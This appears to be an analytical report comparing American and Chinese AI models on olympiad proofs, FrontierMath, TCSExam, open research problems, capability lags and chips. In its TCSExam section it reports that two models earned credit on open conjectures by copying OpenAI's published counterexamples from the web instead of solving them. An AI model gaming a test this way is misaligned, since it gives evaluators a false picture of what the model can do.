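Many of these systems use a model to recognise good proofs, and many unofficial scores also rely on a model for the marking. *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025) reported a failed attempt to automate the marking of the 2025 United States olympiad, even though the judge model had the marking scheme and a correct solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues returned to the same six problems with newer models in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). Several of the team work in Huawei's Foundation Model Department.

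They took correct solutions and planted errors that should cost a chosen number of points under the marking scheme. The result was 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs, which two experts marked independently. The team then measured how closely the marks from 14 models agreed with the human marks, using a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²/49.

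Here *O*ᵢⱼ is how often one marker gives *i* points and the other gives *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the weights are squares, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one point.

The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. They gave the same mark to only 58% of the proofs, though they were within a point of each other on 85%. IMO coordinators and team leaders meet to settle such differences. Even with a marking scheme and a reference solution, every model stayed below 0.70, which some researchers treat as the minimum for automated marking in education. Without the scheme and solution, the best model reached 0.53.

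The team looked more closely at four models. The first two columns below come from a standard method, which takes the most common of 16 marks. The other two come from the team's own method, MABGrader, in which a model argues for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rates how fair the arguments are, returning most often to the marks that look promising. A positive error means the model's marks were too high.

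| Model | Agreement, standard method | Average error in points | Agreement, MABGrader | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Three of the four models gave too many points under the standard method. Asking each model once instead of 16 times produced almost the same average errors, so the generosity is consistent and more votes will not remove it. MABGrader reduced it, but Kimi-K2.5's low agreement shows that an average error close to zero can be misleading, because its marks were still often wrong and those that were too high roughly cancelled out those that were too low.

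The sample is small, and mistakes planted in a polished solution may be harder to notice than those a model makes itself. The judges in Cline's and Anthropic's tests were also mostly newer models. The exact size of the errors therefore won't carry over to other tests, but their direction may well. Moshkov and colleagues found that the models that checked NVIDIA's IMO proofs were also too generous.

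A complete proof already deserves the full 7 points, so generous marking cannot inflate its score. Generous marking mostly helps systems with several incomplete proofs, which is another reason to doubt the gold-level scores of the cheaper Chinese models in Cline's test.

A perfect score may be undeserved if the judge choosing the proofs misses a gap completely, and repeated attempts make this more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 100. If a system writes 100 flawed proofs and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge accepts at least one. If a similar model then awards the final mark, it may make the same mistake. The official graders in Shanghai had no part in choosing the proofs, so it is much harder to get a 42 from them in this way.

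Lean also prevents this error, provided that the formal statement is right. Leang and colleagues ran the 30 AIME 2026 problems without the judge that compares the formal statement with the original problem. Lean accepted 11 proofs, 5 of which came with the wrong answer. Most of those five proved a weaker claim than the one in the problem. This is less of a risk for HOA's IMO results because Axiom Math had fixed the formal statements beforehand and HOA could not change them.

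### Models and systems in the comparison between countries

No published experiment appears to have run Huawei's or Xiaohongshu's competition model with and without its harness. Outsiders can't run this comparison because neither company has released its competition system. An informative test would run dots-note-3.0 and an American model such as GPT-5.6 Sol alone and in Xiaohongshu's harness, several times each way and with the same amount of computing power. People would then mark the proofs without knowing their source.

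Until then, the other experiments only suggest what is possible. The two Chinese entries each scored 12 points more than NVIDIA's, about as much as GLM 5.2 gained from AutoFyn. But NVIDIA also had an elaborate harness, so software could explain the whole gap only if the Chinese harnesses were better than NVIDIA's by about as much as AutoFyn is better than GLM's ordinary coding agent. That is possible, but it is a lot to attribute to software alone.

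The results on Problem 3 are some evidence that the models themselves were strong. Both Chinese entries solved it and NVIDIA's did not. In the AutoFyn study, the three weaker models failed to solve it in all 18 of their runs, nine of which used AutoFyn. With AutoFyn, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 34.7 points, nearly all of the 35 available on the other five problems, but never solved Problem 3. AutoFyn's developers conclude that the model limits what a harness can add.

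Magenta is a partial counterexample because K2-Horizon-7B solved Problem 3, but it had help from larger models and error reports from Lean. Xiaohongshu's system worked more like AutoFyn, reasoning in prose and running Python, so its success on Problem 3 suggests that its model is stronger than the three that failed in AutoFyn. Huawei's agent is harder to assess because the company has not explained how it verified its proofs.

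Claude Opus 5, a model anyone can buy, earned its unofficial 42 without tools or a harness, so a customer who sends it an olympiad problem can expect something close to that performance. Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned their 42s with purpose-built systems that had to meet a deadline and satisfy the IMO's own graders. That is arguably the harder test, but customers cannot buy or download either system.

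The evidence that Chinese developers have reached parity is stronger for complete systems than for models on their own. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the IMO problems in HOA but not in Codex, although Kimi K3 might have done better in software designed for it.

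## Harder benchmarks and open research problems

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol can both solve all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad in a good harness, but their results differ much more on harder mathematics. University competitions would probably not show this difference, because the best systems already score close to the maximum on them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that ByteDance's Seed Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, while Axiom Math's system and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Research mathematics provides harder tests, including previously unsolved problems.

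### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains 338 problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The base set, Tiers 1 to 3, has 295 problems, and Tier 4 has 43 harder ones. Only twelve problems are public, two of them from Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores are normally for the private problems, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

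A computer marks the answers. The model can reason and run Python for up to a million tokens, then submits a small Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point, and any other answer earns zero. Automatic marking avoids the generosity that Ospanov and colleagues found in model judges, but it doesn't test proof-writing. On the stick game from Shanghai, a model that guessed the right formula from small cases would get full credit under these rules, but probably very little from an IMO grader.

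Automatic marking also needs correct reference answers. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the collection, and in June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. Scores from before that update are not directly comparable with later ones.

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could give its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an analysis of the older version, reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5 Pro had solved eight problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. It therefore did better on the unseen problems, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on the other 28. OpenAI's access also can't explain high scores by Anthropic's models.

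The following scores are for the corrected version of Tier 4. The problem counts are worked out from the percentages.

| Model | Developer | Score | Problems solved out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 88% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83% | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | about 75% | about 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | about 39% | about 16 |

The Decoder reported the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, as well as Fable 5's 87% on Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), and Kimi K3's from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Epoch AI seems to have run all four tests itself, so these scores are much easier to compare than the assorted IMO scores.

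With only 41 problems, chance could move Kimi K3's score by about 15 points in either direction, which is far too little to explain its 44-point gap with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two-problem gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is almost no evidence that one is better than the other.

The gap looks smaller when measured in time. In April 2026, Ju and colleagues named GPT-5.4 Pro as the leading system on Tier 4, with 38%. Kimi K3 got about the same score by the summer, so it was perhaps a few months behind. The true lag may be longer, because GPT-5.4 Pro was tested on the older version of the test, where wrong reference answers probably lowered its score. It also ran in OpenAI's web interface, which makes the comparison even less exact.

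American models have improved since then. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September. The top score is therefore nearing the maximum on this benchmark too, though Kimi K3's was still far below it. Neither of the Chinese systems that scored 42 in Shanghai appears to have a public FrontierMath score, nor does the dots3-note model that Xiaohongshu released in August.

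### TCSExam

Several newer Chinese models took part in TCSExam, a benchmark of research skills in theoretical computer science, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can do and how fast. Five researchers from Moonshot AI, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute published it on 5 November 2026. They include Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award. TMTPost's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气*, an article on a Chinese technology site, describes its 100 tasks:

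- 20 theorems from papers of 2023 to 2026, which the model has to prove in Lean;
- 30 solver tasks, in which it writes a program for a whole class of problems, such as simplifying electronic circuits;
- 20 constructions, in which it builds an object such as a network or a code and tries to match the best one on record;
- 30 open conjectures, which it has to prove or refute in Lean.

The first three groups are worth 30 points each and the conjectures 10. A construction that beats the record can earn more than 100%. Models get 12 hours for each attempt, and may use the internet only for the constructions and conjectures.

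| Model | Developer | Total | Theorems | Solvers | Constructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 71.9 | 70.0% | 64.7% | 104.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 57.4 | 38.3% | 54.1% | 98.6% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 46.8 | 11.7% | 48.7% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | DeepSeek | 46.0 | 6.7% | 53.1% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 45.5 | 5.0% | 49.1% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 44.8 | 5.0% | 49.2% | 95.1% |
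| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 40.5 | 5.0% | 43.8% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September) | DeepSeek | 40.4 | 0.0% | 48.3% | 86.6% |

The models perform similarly on constructions but very differently on theorems. GPT-6 Astra proved 14 of the 20 theorems. Kimi K3.1 Pro made three attempts at each theorem and succeeded in 23 of 60, while no other Chinese model succeeded in more than 7 of 60. Only some American developers lead the Chinese ones, since Grok 4.6, also from an American company, finished below nearly all the Chinese models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was tested only on a 20-task version of the exam, where it came first, proving four of five theorems to GPT-6 Astra's three.

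A benchmark partly written by Moonshot might be expected to favour Moonshot's models, which makes OpenAI's first place more convincing. The bias could also run the other way, because the team dropped more than 40 theorems that models had solved in trials, which would have hurt whichever models it tested. With only 20 theorems left, the size of OpenAI's lead is also uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro proved one theorem in all three of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra failed to prove it in its only attempt.

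The team also tested how much help the weaker models needed. With three tries at each theorem, Kimi K3 proved 3 of the 20 unaided, 4 when given a list of intermediate results, and 7 when also given the main idea. The September version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 0, 2 and 6 under the same conditions. Finding the idea was part of the difficulty, but both models failed on most of the theorems even when given it. A model with a perfect IMO score could still have this weakness, because olympiad proofs are short and rely on a fixed school syllabus.

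None of the eight models resolved an open conjecture by its own reasoning. Kimi K3.1 Pro and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got credit for two conjectures between them, but they had found OpenAI's published counterexamples online and rewritten them in the required form.

The constructions did produce new mathematics, in the form of small results that a computer can check. Kimi K3 built a network of 124 points and 630 links that contains no triangle and no loop of four, one link more than the previous record. Four other models, two of them Chinese, matched it. Kimi K3 also found a code that uses 25 quantum bits to protect 7 and can detect errors in any five of the 25. The best earlier code of that size could detect errors in any four. GPT-6 Astra independently found a code with the same properties as Kimi K3's.

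### OpenAI's and Anthropic's results on open problems

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, produced by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. According to OpenAI, no one had made progress on the main question of any of the ten for at least a decade. Willison (2026) adds in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that each solution cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. OpenAI released Lean proofs of all ten, but not its prompts or the number of problems it had failed to solve after spending similar sums.

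One of the ten results is that not every group is *sofic*, which had been an open question. A group is a set of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. It is sofic if reshufflings of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Shurui Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that some researchers in the field suspected that key ideas in the August results came from their own unpublished work. Checking a proof in Lean can show whether it is correct, but not where its ideas came from.

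In September OpenAI proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speeds in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A large group of agents found the proof in 88 hours and wrote it in about 230,000 lines of Lean. Mathematicians disputed who deserved credit and whether the Lean statement captured the original problem.

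On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Also on 20 November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. They used AI heavily and published a Lean library of about 600,000 lines.

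Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The usual illustration compares the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both become sums with a huge number of terms. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, but the new result proves that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. AI wrote both proofs, and both come with Lean versions.

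On 2 December Anthropic answered the invariant subspace problem. Every square matrix of complex numbers, acting on a space of at least two dimensions, keeps some line through the origin in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in the standard infinite-dimensional space, called a separable Hilbert space. An internal Claude model built an operator that keeps no closed subspace in place apart from the trivial ones. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), an article in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, says that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks.

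### The Ghys conjecture and other Chinese results

The strongest known research result from a Chinese model is a proof of the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, announced in October 2026. Xu Disheng of Great Bay University and his former student Zhang Jiesong found it with Intern-S2, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also helped to develop SU-01. A Peking University team then formally verified the proof and published the code. *国内学者使用国产大模型攻克世界级数学难题* (Zhao, 2026) describes Xu and Zhang as the first Chinese scientists to solve a world-class mathematical problem with a Chinese model.

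The French mathematician Étienne Ghys posed the conjecture in 1995. It concerns Anosov systems, in which repeating one rule stretches distances in some directions and shrinks them in the others, everywhere in a space. A simple example takes two complex numbers *z* and *w*, replaces them with 2*z* + *w* and *z* + *w*, and drops the whole-number parts. Each step multiplies distances by about 2.62 in one direction and about 0.38 in another. Nearby points soon end up far apart, so the motion looks chaotic even though the rule is simple algebra. Ghys conjectured that every Anosov system on a finite space is equivalent to an algebraic rule of this kind, provided that it is smooth in the strict sense used for complex numbers. The new proof covers spaces with three complex dimensions.

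Xu and the Fields medalist Artur Avila had already worked on the problem without finding a workable approach. Liu Xiaojie (2026) describes Xu's work with Intern-S2 in *国产大模型攻克世界级数学难题，AI正在改写数学研究*. Xu's group began to collaborate with the laboratory in early 2026 and advised it on training material and tests. By late July, the model had improved enough that Xu gave it the conjecture. Its first report was 400 pages long and contained both dead ends and promising ideas, some of them from a branch of geometry that Zhang did not know well. The mathematicians picked out the promising parts and prompted the model again. Over seven more rounds, its map of open questions grew from 15 to 389, and the team assembled the full proof from the results.

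The two experts clearly did much of the work, so the proof is better evidence of what they and Intern-S2 can do together than of what the model can do alone. The same is true, to some extent, of Alpöge's work with Claude. Zhao also reports that Xie Junyi, a mathematician at Peking University, had tried the problem with GPT-6 and not found a proof. This is a rare case of an American and a Chinese model being tried on the same open problem, but the comparison isn't fair, because nothing suggests that GPT-6 had comparable guidance. At the least, a Chinese model was good enough to help specialists get past a point where they had been stuck for years.

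Peking University was involved in an earlier result that relied on an American model for the reasoning. Ju and colleagues, most of them at Chinese institutions, built two agents called Rethlas and Archon. Rethlas writes a proof in ordinary prose and has a separate agent check it, and Archon translates the finished proof into Lean. In April 2026 the researchers reported that the pair had answered an algebra question that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, with essentially no human help. Rethlas found the key to the proof, an older theorem, through a search engine covering 13.6 million mathematical statements.

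Both of Rethlas's agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Shurui Liu, who worked on the system, said that on a separate problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof in its web interface, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. The Chinese contribution was the harness and the search engine. Such results show that Chinese universities have the expertise for this kind of research, but they are not evidence that Chinese models could have done the same.

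### Inferring a gap from published breakthroughs

No Chinese developer is known to have produced a result as prominent as the Riemann hypothesis. That would be surprising if Chinese models were as good as American ones at research, so it is some evidence of a gap. It is a poor measure of the gap's size, because the number of famous problems a company solves also depends on several things besides its model's ability.

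The number of results a developer can report depends partly on how many problems it attempts. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model and grouped them into 372 families of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly one attempt in eleven led to a family of results. A company with an equally good model that tried 40 problems could expect about four, perhaps none of them on a well-known problem. At $2,000 a problem, the upper figure OpenAI gave in August, 4,000 attempts would cost $8 million. OpenAI had not verified about half of the manuscripts when it released them. Within days it withdrew three and revised fourteen, so the raw count overstates what the model achieved.

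Open problems also vary widely in difficulty. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to three GPT models in turn, passing on only those the previous model had left unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by a new instance of the model that had written them. Each stage typically cost between about $0.40 and $1.70 per conjecture. No experts marked the answers, and some were of little value. One counterexample was the trivial group (the group with a single element), which the conjecture's authors had probably meant to exclude. Even so, if a model can often produce a plausible answer to an open question for a dollar or two, the number of open questions a company has answered means little unless we know which ones they were.

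Companies also differ in their staff. Alpöge took part in five of the major results on Shurui Liu's list for July to November. For one, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, he used Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model. Another company with the same model but no such mathematician might not have found the counterexample. Xu and Zhang had a similar role in the Ghys proof, and Chinese developers may have made fewer such arrangements with mathematicians so far.

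The best American results often came from unreleased models, including those behind the August solutions, the 722 manuscripts and the invariant subspace proof. Chinese laboratories may also have stronger internal models, but may prefer not to use their computing power on famous conjectures or to publish what they find. There are good reasons to hold back. In September, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, warned that AI companies could harm mathematics by using open problems to test their models' ability, partly because mathematicians might not have time to check the results and establish who deserves credit.

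FrontierMath and TCSExam avoid most of these complications, because every developer's model gets the same problems and no developer can hide a bad score. The leading American models beat the best Chinese ones tested by at least 44 points on FrontierMath's hardest tier and by 32 on TCSExam's theorems. The two benchmarks are therefore a better guide to the size of the gap than the list of breakthroughs, at least for models that outsiders can test.

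A fairer comparison of models on open problems would be easy to arrange. The TCSExam team suggests testing models offline on conjectures that are still open on the day of the test, so that nobody can look up a rival's solution. Jenne and colleagues' public collection of conjectures grows every week, but so far they have reported results only for OpenAI's models.

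## Overall capability gaps, open weights and chips

FrontierMath and TCSExam cover mathematics, and a developer can do well on them while trailing in other kinds of work. For a broader comparison, evaluators combine many tests into one index and estimate how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to about eight months.

### Turning scores into months

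The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) score models on a scale adapted from exam design, which estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the stronger one has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Evaluators usually convert the gap into time because few people have a feel for such numbers.

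Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. The first public closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was

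29 + 31 + 4 = 64 days.

By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, and using that date gives a gap of 52 days. The 52-day figure matters to Moonshot's customers and the 64-day figure to people who run the model themselves. The 93-day figure measures how dated the best open-weight model had become by December.

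A small difference in score can mean a large difference in time. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Ergo scored only 14 points less than Kimi, but its lag behind the closed models was 84 days longer. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368, 31 points ahead of Kimi. That gap cannot yet be measured in months because no open-weight model has reached 368.

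### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI has compared American and Chinese models on its Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, and every leading model in that time has been American. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight and closed models from any country. CAISI tested only one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a separate estimate for hacking skills.

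| Evaluator | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models at hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
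| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | November 2026 | 64 days at release |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a well-known public test, and its questions can leak into training data. The Olympiad problems were new in July, so the Chinese entries had neither advantage.

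The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticizes CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag. It points out that the agency, which concluded that the gap was widening, probably has its own political agenda, and that Artificial Analysis's figures show a roughly constant gap. The suspicion is reasonable, but the analysis of private tests gives a similar lag, so CAISI's estimate is hardly an outlier. CAISI's results by subject are more useful here, because mathematics was the one area in which DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models. A comparison based on mathematics alone would therefore have made DeepSeek look closer to them than it was overall.

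Random error also affects the estimated lags. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2 an index score of 144.6 in December 2025, with a plausible range from 141.0 to 147.2. Edwards and Emberson's average lag of four months corresponds to eight points, or about two points a month, so an error of three points would change a lag estimate by about a month and a half. Their finding that the lag had grown from three months to four since the previous October is therefore weak evidence of a widening gap.

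The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an American lead of 2.7%, which sounds much smaller. Such percentages depend on where the scale starts. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8, only 18% below the 154.0 scored by Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025.

### The released dots3-note on ARC-AGI

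Xiaohongshu's dots3-note Preview, the public relative of the model that scored 42 in Shanghai, has an outside score on ARC-AGI-2. In this test, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games instead. ARC Prize, which runs both tests, lists these results among others:

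| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | 60.4% | None listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| dots3-note Preview | Xiaohongshu | 14 August | 76.8% | None listed |
| GPT-6 | OpenAI | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 21 September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
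| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | DeepSeek | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |

Dots3-note's 76.8% is a good result for a model of its size. It scored 16 points higher than Kimi K3, which has ten times as many parameters, and also beat Grok 4.7, a newer American model. But it was well behind the leading American models. Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% on 9 June, so dots3-note was at least 66 days behind on this test. The score is some evidence that Xiaohongshu's models can reason outside olympiad mathematics, although the branch used for the Olympiad may do better or worse on these puzzles.

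A gap in points can be misleading when progress is sudden, as it has been on ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek's best listed model scored 5.81%, 94 points behind GPT-6, but OpenAI's own best model had scored only 7.78% in July. Measured in time, DeepSeek was little more than three months behind as of October. The lag will stay that short only if DeepSeek makes the same leap, which no Chinese model on ARC Prize's list has done yet.

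### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that when Kimi K3 came out in July, some analysts thought it could cut the American lead to weeks. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out, so they were too optimistic. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as Kimi K3 with further training, so Moonshot made the gain without building a new model from scratch.

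Artificial Analysis also compares current models on a broad Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Kimi scored 55 at launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. For a few weeks, a Chinese model was level with or ahead of most of the best public American models on the index. By early December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models in November, but a change in the index's tests could explain some of the difference.

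Mathematics does not seem to be one of Kimi's strengths. It was two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index but 14 points behind on TCSExam, where it did much worse at proving theorems. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Mathematics was, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro's best subject in CAISI's tests. The difficulty of the mathematics probably matters, since proving a recent research theorem is much harder than answering most test questions.

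Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, November 2026) reports the company's claim that the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's in performance. ARC Prize does not list the model, and Raschka's comparison omits it because Alibaba has not released the weights. If the claim is right, the best Chinese model may be closer to the American leaders than Kimi's score suggests, but there is little independent evidence either way.

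### Released models and private ones

*Two Loops* (Ngor Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. The strongest American models are available only as paid services, and companies often use stronger versions internally before releasing them. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in these comparisons earlier with private models.

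An internal version of OpenAI's Astra had solved ten open mathematical problems by 1 August, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 2 September, so OpenAI had a strong version at least a month before releasing it. Moonshot must also have had Kimi K3.1 Pro for some time before its release, so Kimi's true lag is its public lag plus the American delay minus the Chinese delay. Neither delay is known, but if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the public figures make China look closer than it is.

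Open-weight models are also a poor proxy for Chinese models, since Amazon's Ergo is open-weight but American, and Qwen4-Max is Chinese but closed. Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's competition systems are private too, so comparisons of open-weight models exclude the two systems that scored 42 in Shanghai.

Open weights can help both a developer and its rivals. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the download site Hugging Face and argues that this wide use speeds up improvement. NVIDIA was able to use DeepSeek's models to prepare the training data for its Olympiad entry because their weights are also open.

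### The dispute over training on American outputs

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The technique is common. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, used DeepSeek's outputs to train its olympiad model SU-01. The dispute is about closed American models, whose owners forbid customers from using their outputs to build competing models.

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but have stayed close to American ones only by exploiting loopholes in the chip controls and by carrying out "large-scale distillation attacks" that harvest American innovations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sells competing models and favours tighter controls, so its account needs independent support.

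A joint British and American government test of hacking skills gives some support to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 performed well below the level its general scores would suggest. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

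American companies put safeguards on their public models to block this kind of work, so a model trained on the outputs of those models would see few examples of it. That would produce the pattern in the test, but the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had chosen to train less on hacking. The test does not distinguish between these explanations, and no published figure seems to show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from any American model.

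A Chinese model's scores would still be valid if it had been trained by distillation, because the model would still have solved the problems. But distillation would change how to interpret the lag. A developer that learns mainly from a rival's released models can follow a few months behind but would struggle to take the lead, and could fall further back if the rival found a way to prevent this.

### What an Olympiad run on Ascend chips would show

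Huawei has not confirmed that its Olympiad agent ran on the company's own Ascend chips. If it both trained and ran the agent on them, the perfect score would show that Huawei, at least, can make its chips and software work well enough to build a system of that standard. That would be an achievement for Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model.

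It would reveal very little about scale, because an Olympiad run is small. NVIDIA's entry used about 530 chips at a time. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the peak speed of NVIDIA's B300, which is somewhat newer than the chips NVIDIA used for the contest. On paper, fewer than 4,000 Ascend 950s could therefore have matched NVIDIA's run. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of 15,488 chips, about four times that number. Weaker software would raise the number needed, but Huawei could spare the chips for nine hours.

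Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and serving millions of customers takes more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and NVIDIA to make 5.9 million chips that are much faster. It converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, an NVIDIA chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and NVIDIA's to 23 million, so Huawei would supply less than 4% as much computing power.

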